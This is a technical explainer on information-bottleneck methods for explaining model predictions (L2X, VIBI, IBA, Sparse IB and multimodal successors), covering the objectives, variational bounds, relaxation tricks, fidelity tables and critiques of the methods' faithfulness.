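# Information-bottleneck explanations of model predictions: selecting minimal sufficient subgraphs and input subsets, and checking them

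## The information bottleneck and explanation by part of the input

An information-bottleneck explanation of a model's prediction is a small part of the input that is enough to produce that prediction. The part might be one sentence of a document for a text classifier, or a handful of bonds in a molecule for a network that predicts chemical properties. The name comes from the information bottleneck (IB), a principle from information theory for summarising one variable while keeping the information it carries about another. Researchers have built several systems on this principle, mainly for text and graphs. These systems differ considerably in how they define "small" and in whether they explain an existing model or train a new one.

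*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) includes a simple example from IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 labelled film reviews. The reviewer calls a film "unrealistic, boring and way too long", then discusses the heroine's struggle with herself and the film's possible value to its director. The review's true label is negative, and the paper's classifier also labelled it negative. A reader who saw only the six quoted words would call the review negative, and anyone who wants to know why the classifier did so can reasonably start by checking whether it would give the same label from those words alone. In work on language, such a passage is called a rationale.

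When the input is a molecule, its parts are atoms and bonds, which can be drawn as the nodes and edges of a graph. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* that biochemists want to find the functional groups in such a graph, the clusters of atoms that give the molecule its properties. A standard example is the hydroxy group, written -OH. A molecule that has one often dissolves in water, according to Miao, Liu and Li (2022) in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. If a network predicts that a carbon chain ending in -OH is soluble, we hope the explanation will pick out the -OH.

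The network here is usually a graph neural network (GNN). It gives each node a vector of numbers, at first just a description of the atom, and then updates all the vectors in rounds. In each round a node v collects the vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own,

h_v ← q(h_v, {h_u : u a neighbour of v}),

where q is a small trained network. After three rounds an atom's vector depends on everything within three bonds of it. The GNN then adds up or averages the node vectors and predicts from the result. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that several existing networks for molecules fit this one scheme, which they named message passing. The mixing is also the reason one cannot simply read the important bonds off a trained GNN: by the last round every vector contains some of its neighbourhood.

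For both text and graphs, a selector network takes the whole input and outputs a mask, which has a value of 1 for each part to keep and 0 for each part to drop. A second network, the predictor, receives only the parts that the mask keeps. A selection is sufficient if it still gives the same prediction. The whole input is always sufficient, so the selector also needs a penalty that pushes it to keep less. The IB penalizes information and not, at least officially, the number of parts.

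### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning Z.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

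KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow p using a code designed for q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and most of the later argument relies on this property. It is not symmetric. The divergence is 0.53 bits if we assume a coin is fair when it lands heads nine times in ten, and 0.74 bits if we assume it lands heads nine times in ten when it is fair.

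Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

The mutual information I(Z;Y) is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(z,y) and the product p(z)p(y), which would be the joint distribution if Z and Y were independent. Swapping Z and Y leaves mutual information unchanged, whereas swapping the two distributions in a KL divergence generally changes its value.

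### The objective on three bits

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal when only some of it matters. Speech was one of their examples. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, and someone who cares only about the words loses nothing by throwing the rest away; someone who wants to identify the speaker loses a great deal. Relevance therefore has to come from outside the signal, and they let a second variable Y supply it. Given X and Y, one looks for the summary Z of X that maximises

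I(Z;Y) − βI(X;Z).

The prediction term I(Z;Y) raises the objective when Z contains more information about Y. The compression term I(X;Z) lowers it by β for each bit of information Z contains about X, whether or not that bit helps predict Y. (Tishby and colleagues put β on the other term and minimised I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y). Dividing by their β and changing the sign gives the form above with a weight of 1/β, so a large β in their paper corresponds to a small one here.) Because Z is produced from X alone, without using Y, it cannot contain more information about Y than it does about X. This is the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

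Now let X consist of three independent fair bits, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and let Y equal X₁. Let Z be a subset of the bits, the same subset for every input. Keeping only X₁ reveals 1 bit about Y and retains 1 bit of X, for a score of 1 − β. Keeping all three bits also reveals 1 bit about Y but retains 3 bits of X. The last column of the table is for a variant in which X₂ is a copy of X₁.

| Bits kept | Score, independent bits | Score, X₂ a copy of X₁ |
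|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 − β | 1 − β |
| X₂ | −β | 1 − β |
| X₁, X₂ | 1 − 2β | 1 − β |
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 − 3β | 1 − 2β |

When the bits are independent, the optimal subset is X₁ alone for every β strictly between 0 and 1, as desired. At β = 0 there is no compression penalty, so all subsets containing X₁ tie. At β = 1, X₁ ties with the empty set. Above 1, the optimum switches abruptly to the empty set, because the penalty for including X₁ now exceeds the one bit of predictive information it provides.

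This result extends beyond three bits. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that whenever Y is a function of X, as they think it is in most real classification problems, Z = Y attains the best possible score, (1 − β)H(Y), for every β from 0 to 1. At β = 1, many summaries tie for the best score, including one that equals Y with some probability and is otherwise blank. Increasing β therefore does not produce progressively coarser summaries.

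The single word "negative" is an optimal summary of the film review by this measure. It predicts the label perfectly and retains no more information than it must, but it explains nothing. Any explanation comes entirely from the added restriction that Z be a piece of the input, and a selector can get around even that by signalling the label through which pieces it keeps.

Restricting Z to a subset of the input can also lower the β above which the empty set scores highest. For example, with the same independent bits, let Y be 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 when they agree. An unrestricted Z could encode only whether they differ, which takes 1 bit. A subset must include both bits to give any information about Y, so it scores 1 − 2β, which is less than the empty set's score of 0 once β exceeds 1/2. In general, a sufficient subset X_S scores higher than the empty set only when β is below H(Y)/H(X_S).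 For a 50-bit sentence that determines the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, β would have to be below 0.02.

The copied bit raises a different problem. X₁ alone, X₂ alone and the two together all score 1 − β, because a copy adds no information to the original. If size is measured by the number of parts selected, only the single bits are minimal, but if it is measured by information content, the pair is minimal too. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the IB as a relaxation of an older idea in statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps all the information X holds about Y and can be computed from any other summary that does so. X₁ and X₂ are interchangeable by this definition, since each can be computed from the other, but they are different explanations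 because they point to different places in the input. Near-copies are common in real text, where a reviewer who dislikes a film, for example, tends to say so more than once.

### Two bounds that make it trainable

The compression and prediction terms can be computed by hand for three bits, but not for reviews or molecules. The compression term requires p(z), the probability of a given selection across all possible inputs, and the prediction term requires p(y|z), the distribution of labels among all the inputs that could have led to that selection. A data set that contains each review once gives no direct estimate of either. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) mention two tractable cases, one with only discrete variables and one with jointly Gaussian variables. The Gaussian case does not fit documents, and the discrete case helps only when the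 possible values are few enough to enumerate. They therefore replace each intractable distribution with an approximation, and use the fact that KL divergence is never negative to show the direction of the error.

Start with the prediction term. With E for the average over the data and over any randomness in Z,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)].

Put a neural network q(y|z), the predictor, in the place of p(y|z). For every z the divergence KL(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)) is at least zero, which amounts to saying that log p(y|z) is on average at least as large as log q(y|z). Hence

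I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The remaining term, E[log q(y|z)], is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that classifiers already minimise.

For the compression term,

I(X;Z) = E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)].

Here p(z|x) is no trouble, being simply what the selector does with input x. For p(z) substitute a fixed distribution r(z), the prior. By the same inequality log p(z) is on average at least as large as log r(z), and so

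I(X;Z) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The first bound is a floor under the quantity to increase and the second a ceiling over the quantity to reduce, so together they give a loss that one can safely minimise:

−E[log q(y|z)] + β E[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))].

The tightness of this bound depends on the two approximations. A good predictor closes the first gap. The second closes only if r matches the true p(z), which a prior fixed in advance seldom does, so the compression penalty is usually too large, and the choice of prior determines what it over-penalizes. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) selects sentences and in effect puts the prior on the mask, giving every sentence the same fixed probability of being kept, the prior rate. The penalty then depends on which sentences are kept or dropped, not on the information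 in them. If the prior rate is 0.1, keeping a sentence with certainty adds log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, whatever the sentence contains, while dropping it with certainty adds 0.15 bits. A verbatim copy of a sentence already kept therefore adds as much as the original, although it would add nothing under the exact objective.

Alemi and colleagues found the same collapse on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, although their Z was a vector of noisy numbers rather than a selected part of the input. With β at 0.001, their network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.38% for a comparable ordinary network. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01, where Z no longer retained the log₂ 10 bits needed to tell ten digits apart. In exact theory, the threshold would be 1. The difference presumably comes from the fixed prior and the restricted form of Z, and it means that people have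 to find a workable β by trial.

### Sampling a mask and still getting gradients

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. A sampled mask value of 0 or 1 provides no such gradient, because a slight change in the keep-probability usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged. An older estimator, REINFORCE, avoids this problem by weighting random samples by their results, but its estimates are noisy, and Paranjape and colleagues found it quite unstable. They and many others instead use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, developed independently.

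It begins by moving the randomness outside the network. To draw one of n options with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, take a uniform random number uᵢ for each option, turn it into so-called Gumbel noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ), and pick the option with the largest log pᵢ + gᵢ. This reproduces the probabilities exactly. Then a softmax with a temperature τ replaces the hard choice of the largest:

yᵢ = exp[(log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ] / Σⱼ exp[(log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ].

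The result is a set of fractions that add up to 1. For a mask value m with keep-probability p there are only two options, and the formula shrinks to

m = σ([log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))]/τ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

If p = 0.8 and the random number u is 0.3, the mask value m is 0.63 at temperature τ = 1 and 0.995, almost a full "keep", at τ = 0.1. At either temperature, m exceeds one half in 80% of draws, matching p. Because m now varies smoothly with p, gradients can pass through it.

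The drawback of this relaxation is that it depends on a temperature. At low temperatures the mask is nearly 0-or-1, but the gradients vary greatly from sample to sample. Raising the temperature makes the gradients steadier, but the predictor then trains on parts of the input that are only partially included. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature and gradually lower it. They also offer a "straight-through" version, which gives the predictor hard values and uses the soft ones only to compute the gradient. Maddison and colleagues state that the gradients are biased for the discrete problem. A selector trained this way optimizes a relaxed version of the problem, so its final hard mask may not be the best one for the original.

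### Fixing the number of parts: L2X

*Learning to Explain* (L2X) uses almost everything described so far except the compression term. The user picks a number k, and the selector looks for the k parts of each input that maximise I(X_S;Y). L2X uses the lower bound above for the prediction term, with a single predictor that receives zeros in place of missing parts. To sample k parts, it draws k relaxed one-of-n vectors and takes the largest value for each part. Without a method like this, the search would be infeasible, because there are about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 10 words out of 400.

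Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a convolutional network that classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. L2X selected ten words from each review, and the reviews averaged 231 words. When the network received those ten words with the rest blanked out, it gave the same label as it had for the full review in 90.8% of the test reviews. Over 500 reviews, people who saw the ten words agreed with the network 84.4% of the time, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read the full reviews. This comparison somewhat favors L2X, because the 84.4% excludes reviews that people judged neutral from the ten words. When L2X selected a single sentence per review for a different network, the figures were about 84% for the network and 77.4% for people.

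A fixed k can be too large or too small. In the example with three independent bits and Y equal to X₁, k = 1 finds the right bit, but k = 2 adds an irrelevant one, and X₁ with X₂ scores the same as X₁ with X₃. If Y instead depends on whether X₁ and X₂ differ, k = 1 finds nothing, since neither bit alone has any information about Y. Miao and colleagues raise the same problem for molecules. Groups that make a molecule soluble, such as -OH and -NH₂, are of similar size, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to -C₁₀H₉, and one molecule may have several groups scattered across it. They therefore replace the limit on size with a limit on I(G_S;G), the information that the subgraph G_S retains about the whole graph G, so the size can vary from molecule to molecule. This is an improvement, but the user must now choose β instead of k, and β is harder to interpret in advance.

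### Which model, and which Y

L2X is a post hoc explainer. It trains a selector to explain the outputs of a trained model, without changing that model. The system of Paranjape and colleagues is a self-explaining model that trains its selector and predictor together, and the predictor never receives the sentences that the selector drops.

A post hoc explainer suits someone who needs to understand a model already in use. However, testing its selection means feeding the model altered inputs, such as ten words surrounded by blanks, and the distribution shift may affect the model's predictions. The predictor in a self-explaining model is trained on such inputs from the start, and it cannot rely on a sentence it never receives. It is usually less accurate than one that sees the whole input, because it has less information. Miao and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are always suboptimal, because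 they fit a selector to a predictor that was trained without a bottleneck. This seems fair as a claim about solving the IB problem, but training a new model does not explain the existing one, even if the new model scores better.

The meaning of Y is a separate choice. Alemi and colleagues use the true label, while L2X uses the model's output. For a classifier that is right nine times in ten, the two differ on one review in ten. One review that Chen and colleagues print praises a thriller for its "solid police work", but the network classified it as negative. L2X looks for the words that led to the negative prediction. An explainer aimed at the true label would look for the praise instead, which would tell its user little about the network.

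*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for testing GNN explainers, holds that an explanation has to reflect what the network does, because the network may have learned patterns that differ from human-defined labels. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) considers whether Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, should be faithful to the model or to the data, and concludes that neither choice is right in general. This is surely the better answer, since a chemist who wants to know what makes molecules dissolve is asking about the data, whereas an auditor is asking about the model.

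Even when Y is the model's output, an IB explainer can select an input that the model ignores. Suppose again that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and that the model uses only X₂. Its output shares exactly 1 bit of information with each of them, because the two are always equal in the data. The explainer may therefore return X₁ and still attain the best possible score. To find out which bit the model uses, the auditor has to change one without the other, which means giving the model an input that never occurs in the data.

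## VIBI: selecting words and pixels to explain a black-box model

L2X maximises the prediction term and leaves out the compression term. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) includes both. Its method, VIBI (variational information bottleneck for interpretation), is a post hoc explainer for a black box, meaning a model whose outputs one can collect without looking at its weights.

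The user first divides the input into chunks, which may be words, sentences or square blocks of pixels, and chooses a number k. The selector gives every chunk a probability and samples k chunks with the same relaxed scheme as L2X. Applying the resulting mask z to the input x gives the explanation t = x ⊙ z, in which everything outside the chosen chunks is zero. The predictor, which Bang and colleagues call the approximator, has to reproduce the black box's output y from t. In their example, a black box predicts from the sentence "I cough a lot at night" whether the writer has flu. With k = 2, the selector keeps "cough" and "night", and the approximator has to reach the same prediction from those two words.

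The two networks train together on the objective

I(t,y) − βI(x,t).

The kept content t takes the place of Z in the earlier formula, while the lower-case z is only the mask. The error in the compression term comes from this difference between t and z.

### A compression bound looser than the trivial one

The prediction term gets the usual lower bound, with the approximator as q(y|t). For the compression term, Bang and colleagues use

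I(x,t) ≤ I(x,z) + C.

VIBI then bounds I(x,z) with a fixed prior r(z) and drops C because it is constant. The remaining training penalty is βE[KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))], which depends only on the mask.

The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, by Bang and colleagues (2019), gives the constant C as H(x), the entropy of the entire input, so the bound is I(x,t) ≤ I(x,z) + H(x). But I(x,t) can never exceed H(x), because nothing can share more information with x than x contains. Adding the non-negative I(x,z) can only loosen that limit. The derivation first reaches I(x,t) ≤ I(x,z) + H(x|z), whose right-hand side is exactly H(x), and then replaces H(x|z) with the larger H(x). The final bound therefore exceeds H(x) by I(x,z). Training reduces I(x,z), so it can at best lower the bound to H(x).

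A lower penalty therefore need not mean a smaller I(x,t). Take the three independent fair bits again, with one selector that always keeps all three and another that always keeps only X₁. Both masks are fixed, so I(x,z) is 0 for both, although I(x,t) is 3 bits for the first and 1 bit for the second. In general, if a dropped chunk cannot be mistaken for a kept one,

I(x,t) = I(x,z) + H(t|z).

The first part is the information in the choice of positions, and the second is the information in the words or pixels at those positions. VIBI penalizes only the first.

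This undermines the paper's main argument for the compression term. Bang and colleagues imagine a film review that uses "great" many times, and compare the two-word explanations "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". They argue that the first shares more information with the review, so the compression term penalizes it more. The exact term penalizes the second more, because once we know that a review contains "great", another "great" is easy to guess and adds few bits, whereas "thought-provoking" is rare and adds many. If the first "great" carries 8 bits, the second 2 and "thought-provoking" 14 (invented figures, but the order is surely right), the repeated pair carries 10 bits and the varied pair 22.

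The trained penalty gives no reason to prefer "thought-provoking" over a repeated "great" either. The IMDB network takes at most 15 sentences of 50 words, or 750 positions. With a uniform prior, a selector that is certain of one position has a penalty of log₂ 750, about 9.6 bits per draw, whatever word is there. If the selector splits its probability equally among eight occurrences of "great", the penalty falls to 6.6 bits, because the distribution is closer to uniform. If anything, this penalty favors the repeated word. A preference for "thought-provoking" could still come from the prediction term, since a second "great" gives the approximator little new information, but L2X has that term too.

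### Fidelity on reviews and digits

Bang and colleagues used VIBI to explain two black-box models they had trained, a recurrent network that classified 87% of IMDB test reviews correctly and a convolutional network that recognised 97% of MNIST digits. They tried several chunk sizes and values of k, and set β to 0.1 for the main fidelity results.

Besides L2X, they compared VIBI with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. They measured fidelity as the percentage of inputs on which an approximation gives the same label as the black box. LIME and SHAP use their own linear approximations here, so the comparison is partly between small linear models and neural networks. They scored L2X and VIBI twice, first giving the approximator the relaxed mask, in which unselected chunks keep small non-zero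 values, and then the hard mask, which sets those values to zero.

| Selection | LIME | SHAP | L2X, relaxed | VIBI, relaxed | L2X, hard | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, 1 sentence | 72.7 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
| IMDB, 5 words | 75.6 | 50.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| IMDB, 3 blocks of 5 words | 67.9 | 49.1 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| MNIST, 4 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 60.9 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 94.8 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
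| MNIST, 6 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 63.7 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 51.1 | 70.1 |
| MNIST, 10 blocks of 4 × 4 pixels | 70.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 83.5 | 93.3 |

The hard-mask scores matter most because the user sees only the selected chunks. VIBI's score on MNIST with four blocks drops from 94.8% to 77.5% when the faint remainder of the image is removed. VIBI usually beats L2X on hard-mask scores, so Bang and colleagues credit its compression term with making information flow through the selected chunks. On IMDB the differences are small and neither method is consistently better. On MNIST they are large, but L2X falls from 65.0% to 51.1% when it keeps six blocks instead of four, then rises to 83.5% with ten. Two extra blocks should not make a digit harder to recognise, so the six-block score seems to reflect poor training more than the lack of a bottleneck. The scores are the best of three runs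 for each method.

In practice, β has very little effect on VIBI's explanations. In the supplement, β ranges from 0.001 to 100, and with five words per review, VIBI's hard-mask fidelity stays between 64.0% and 66.6%. L2X, which amounts to β = 0, scores 63.8%. Unlike the network of Alemi and colleagues, VIBI does not collapse at a large β, because k fixes the number of chunks in the explanation. The final explanation also uses only the ranking of the chunks, which can stay the same even when a large β pushes their probabilities close together.

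### What people made of the explanations

In the IMDB human study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five words from a review and judged its sentiment as positive, negative or neutral. The study used only reviews that the black box had classified correctly, 200 for VIBI and 100 for each other method, with five workers per review. It also included saliency maps, which rank words by how sensitive the output is to small changes in them. VIBI had the highest share of answers matching the black box, at 44.7%. The breakdown in the supplement is less favorable to VIBI. The last column below leaves out the neutral answers.

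| Method | Same label | Opposite label | Neutral | Same label, neutral excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 34.2% | 23.6% | 42.2% | 59% |
| LIME | 33.8% | 17.4% | 48.8% | 66% |
| L2X | 35.6% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 65% |
| VIBI | 44.7% | 33.1% | 22.3% | 57% |

People gave fewer neutral answers with VIBI's words than with L2X's, but when they did choose a label, they were wrong more often. An explanation meant to convey the label fails if it leads to a neutral answer, so VIBI deserves some credit for reducing these. But a user who checks a model with VIBI's words would be misled in a third of cases, nearly twice as often as with L2X's.

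For MNIST, 16 graduate students rated how well four highlighted blocks captured the key features of a digit, on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated 100 images per method, with an average of 4.26 students per image. VIBI averaged 3.53, saliency maps 3.45, L2X 1.94 and LIME 1.37. The ratings measure how well the blocks matched the students' idea of a digit's key features, which may not be the features the network relied on.

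Bang and colleagues also propose using VIBI to decide when to trust a prediction. Their third black box predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on an immune cell, binds to a given fragment of a tumour. It found 79% of the true bindings in the database it was trained on but only 40% in a second database. The black box gave a receptor from the second database a significantly higher score when VIBI highlighted the same amino acids in the same positions as in a receptor from the first database that binds the same fragment. They conclude that a positive prediction is safe to follow in such cases. However, the data from the second database contain only pairs that bind. They can show that matching explanations go with fewer misses, but not how often matching explanations would accompany a false alarm, which a laboratory needs to know before acting on a positive prediction.

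### The approximator is a different model

All of the fidelity scores above compare the black box's label for the full review with the approximator's label for the selected words. The black box never receives the selected words alone. A high score therefore shows only that some trained network can recover the label from the selection. The black box may have used entirely different information, as with the copied bit, or the selector may have encoded the label in the positions it kept.

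One check is to give only the selection to the black box itself. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) did this in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, keeping ten words per text and replacing the rest with zeros. They trained new black boxes on IMDB, on HateXplain (social media posts labelled normal or hateful and offensive) and on AG News (news articles on four topics). The table gives the percentage of texts for which the black box gave the ten words the same label as the full text. AIM is Vo and colleagues' own method.

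| Data set | VIBI | LIME | L2X | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 56.8 | 79.0 | 84.8 | 99.6 |
| HateXplain | 67.3 | 80.6 | 75.3 | 93.0 |
| AG News | 66.6 | 86.6 | 90.1 | 97.9 |

On IMDB, VIBI does little better than guessing at random between the two labels. Deleting the ten words it selected lowered the log-odds of the predicted label by only 0.09 on average, compared with 2.92 for L2X. Nearly a third of VIBI's words were punctuation or common words such as "the", compared with 13% for L2X. Vo and colleagues also grouped synonyms and duplicates, and found more groups in VIBI's selections. They count this against a method, though Bang and colleagues would count it in favour. Even so, VIBI's ten words for one review, which praises an awful action film as "great trash", included "great" twice.

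This is strong evidence against relying on the approximator's score, but weaker evidence about the compression term. VIBI with β = 0 is supposed to be equivalent to L2X, and Vo and colleagues tuned each method for the highest score on this test. A full search should therefore have raised VIBI's score to match L2X's. Either the search left out β = 0 or the two implementations differ in some other way.

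AIM's near-perfect result also needs careful interpretation. During training, AIM repeatedly queries the black box on masked inputs, so it is trained on much the same operation that the test uses. Vo and colleagues then had it select ten words for each possible label of a review. When given the words selected for one label, the IMDB black box predicted that label for 98.1% of reviews; for the other label, the figure was 99.0%. Almost every review therefore contains ten words that are sufficient for "positive" and ten that are sufficient for "negative". So even when the black box itself passes the test, the selected words may not be the ones that decided its original prediction. The zeros also create a distribution shift.

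### Adding noise inside the trained model

A bottleneck inside the black box removes the need for an approximator. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, developed this method for image classifiers under the name information bottleneck attribution (IBA). They leave the trained weights unchanged and pick a layer partway through the network. Each activation R in that layer, one of the numbers it passes on, gives way to

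Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the activation's usual mean and variance. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The remaining layers of the original network then make the prediction. IBA adjusts every λ to minimise the classification loss plus β times an upper bound on I(R;Z), so it removes as much as it can while preserving the prediction. For a single image this takes ten optimization steps, each with ten noisy copies.

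The compression penalty depends on the content of the activation, unlike VIBI's. If R lies r standard deviations from its mean, the penalty in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits) is

−ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1]/2.

At λ = 0.5, an activation one standard deviation from its mean contributes 0.64 bits, and an activation three standard deviations away contributes 2.08 bits. Adding these values over the channels at each location gives a heatmap in bits. In one image, the monkeys' faces receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree receives almost none.

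A score of zero means that the network can reach its prediction with noise in place of that region's activations. Schulz and colleagues caution that the network might still use the region when no noise is present. They also warn that an image with several instances of an object gives the network redundant evidence, some of which the method may discard. The copied bit therefore remains a problem when the model can use either X₁ or X₂, because IBA may replace one with noise even though the model normally uses both. But if the model uses only X₂, noise on X₂ ruins the prediction and noise on X₁ does nothing, so IBA would find the right bit where VIBI might not.

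Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on two image networks against ten baselines. One test measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside a box drawn around the object, over 11,849 images. For ResNet-50, the share was 62%, compared with 47% for the best baseline. A network may legitimately use the background, so this test measures agreement with people as much as faithfulness to the network. A more informative test replaced the weights in the network's final layer with random ones, which should change the heatmaps. IBA's heatmaps changed substantially, while those of two popular gradient-based methods stayed similar even after much of the network was random.

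In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020), Jiang, Tang and colleagues applied IBA to BERT, a 12-layer language model. To test IBA's scores, they deleted the highest-scoring 11% of words and ran the original model without noise. On IMDB, the probability of the target label fell by 0.229, against 0.090 for integrated gradients (a method that averages gradients along a path to the input), 0.038 for LIME and 0.011 for random deletion. IBA also led on two inference data sets, MNLI and RTE. On AG News its drop was 0.029, slightly less than that of integrated gradients or LIME, despite the paper's general claim that IBA outperforms both on all four data sets.

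These results came from a bottleneck after layer 9. By then BERT has mixed information between words many times, so the activations at the position of "liked" also contain information about its neighbours, and a high score there can't be attributed to that word alone. Jiang and colleagues found that layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most useful scores. Layer 1 is easier to interpret because the words are still largely separate. VIBI avoids this ambiguity because it removes the words themselves.

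Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, object that a bottleneck in one layer neglects evidence spread over the others. Their method bounds the information in several layers, and they state that the information it discards is unnecessary for the decision in every layer they target.

Other successors explain models such as CLIP, which places matching images and captions close together in a shared space. There is no class label to preserve, so M2IB, the method in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023), uses the caption as the target when explaining the image, and the image as the target when explaining the caption. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for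 Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, object that different values of β can produce entirely different explanations, and that a KL score cannot mark evidence against a match because it is never negative. Their alternative, NIB, drops both the noise and β. According to the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), NIB improved text interpretability by nearly 59% over earlier methods and ran about 64% faster.

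Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, point out that M2IB and NIB produce a confident heatmap even when the caption has nothing to do with the image, because the objective rewards any statistical link between the two. TIB trains a small additional network to estimate how unreliable each image-caption pair is. The less reliable the pair, the less weight TIB gives to prediction and the more noise it adds. On RefCOCO, a data set that marks the image region each caption describes, the overlap between heatmap and region was 16.3% for TIB, 14.2% for M2IB and 12.0% for NIB. With deliberately altered captions, the figures fell to 11.8%, 8.7% and 7.1%. NIB's advantage over M2IB in the survey does not carry over to this test, and even TIB's heatmaps overlap little with the marked regions.

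## Sparse IB: selecting the sentences a text classifier reads

A self-explaining model predicts from the selected text alone, so it avoids the gap between VIBI's approximator and its black box. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained such a model for text, with a penalty on length instead of a compression term.

Their selector gives each word a probability and samples a mask z of zeros and ones. The predictor then has to predict a rating from the kept words. Training minimises the expected value of

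(prediction error)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|.

The weight λ₁ sets the penalty for each word kept, and λ₂ sets the penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. The selector is trained without labels for which words are right.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on BeerAdvocate, a collection of about 1.6 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. In 994 of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. For appearance, the selector kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model and 38.3% for a linear classifier. For smell and palate, 95.1% and 80.2% of the words the selector kept were in sentences about the right aspect. This score measures only whether the selected words are on topic, so a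 neutral word such as "color" counts as much as "pleasant".

The penalty per word is hard to set, because the user learns only after training how much text it leaves. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) made the masks easier to train by replacing the 0-or-1 draws with a distribution that lets gradients through. Paranjape and colleagues' method, Sparse IB, changes the penalty so that the user sets the desired share of the text directly.

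### A prior rate in place of a price per word

In Sparse IB the parts are sentences. The selector, a BERT model, reads the whole text and gives sentence j a keep-probability θⱼ. The predictor is a second BERT, and the mask blocks the dropped sentences in every attention layer, so their content cannot seep in through neighbouring words. If the task includes a question, the question always stays visible. The loss is

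−E[log q(y | m ⊙ x)] + β Σⱼ KL(θⱼ‖π),

where π is the prior rate and

KL(θ‖π) = θ ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − π)].

For a text of ten sentences and π = 0.2, the penalty in nats comes to:

| Keep-probabilities | Sentences kept on average | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| all ten at 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| two at 0.5, eight at 0.125 | 2 | 0.6 |
| two at 1, eight at 0 | 2 | 5.0 |
| all ten at 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| all ten at 1 | 10 | 16.1 |

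Three of these selectors keep two sentences on average, yet their penalties range from 0, for picking sentences at random, to 5.0. The penalty discourages keeping every sentence, but among selections of the right length it penalizes decisive choices.

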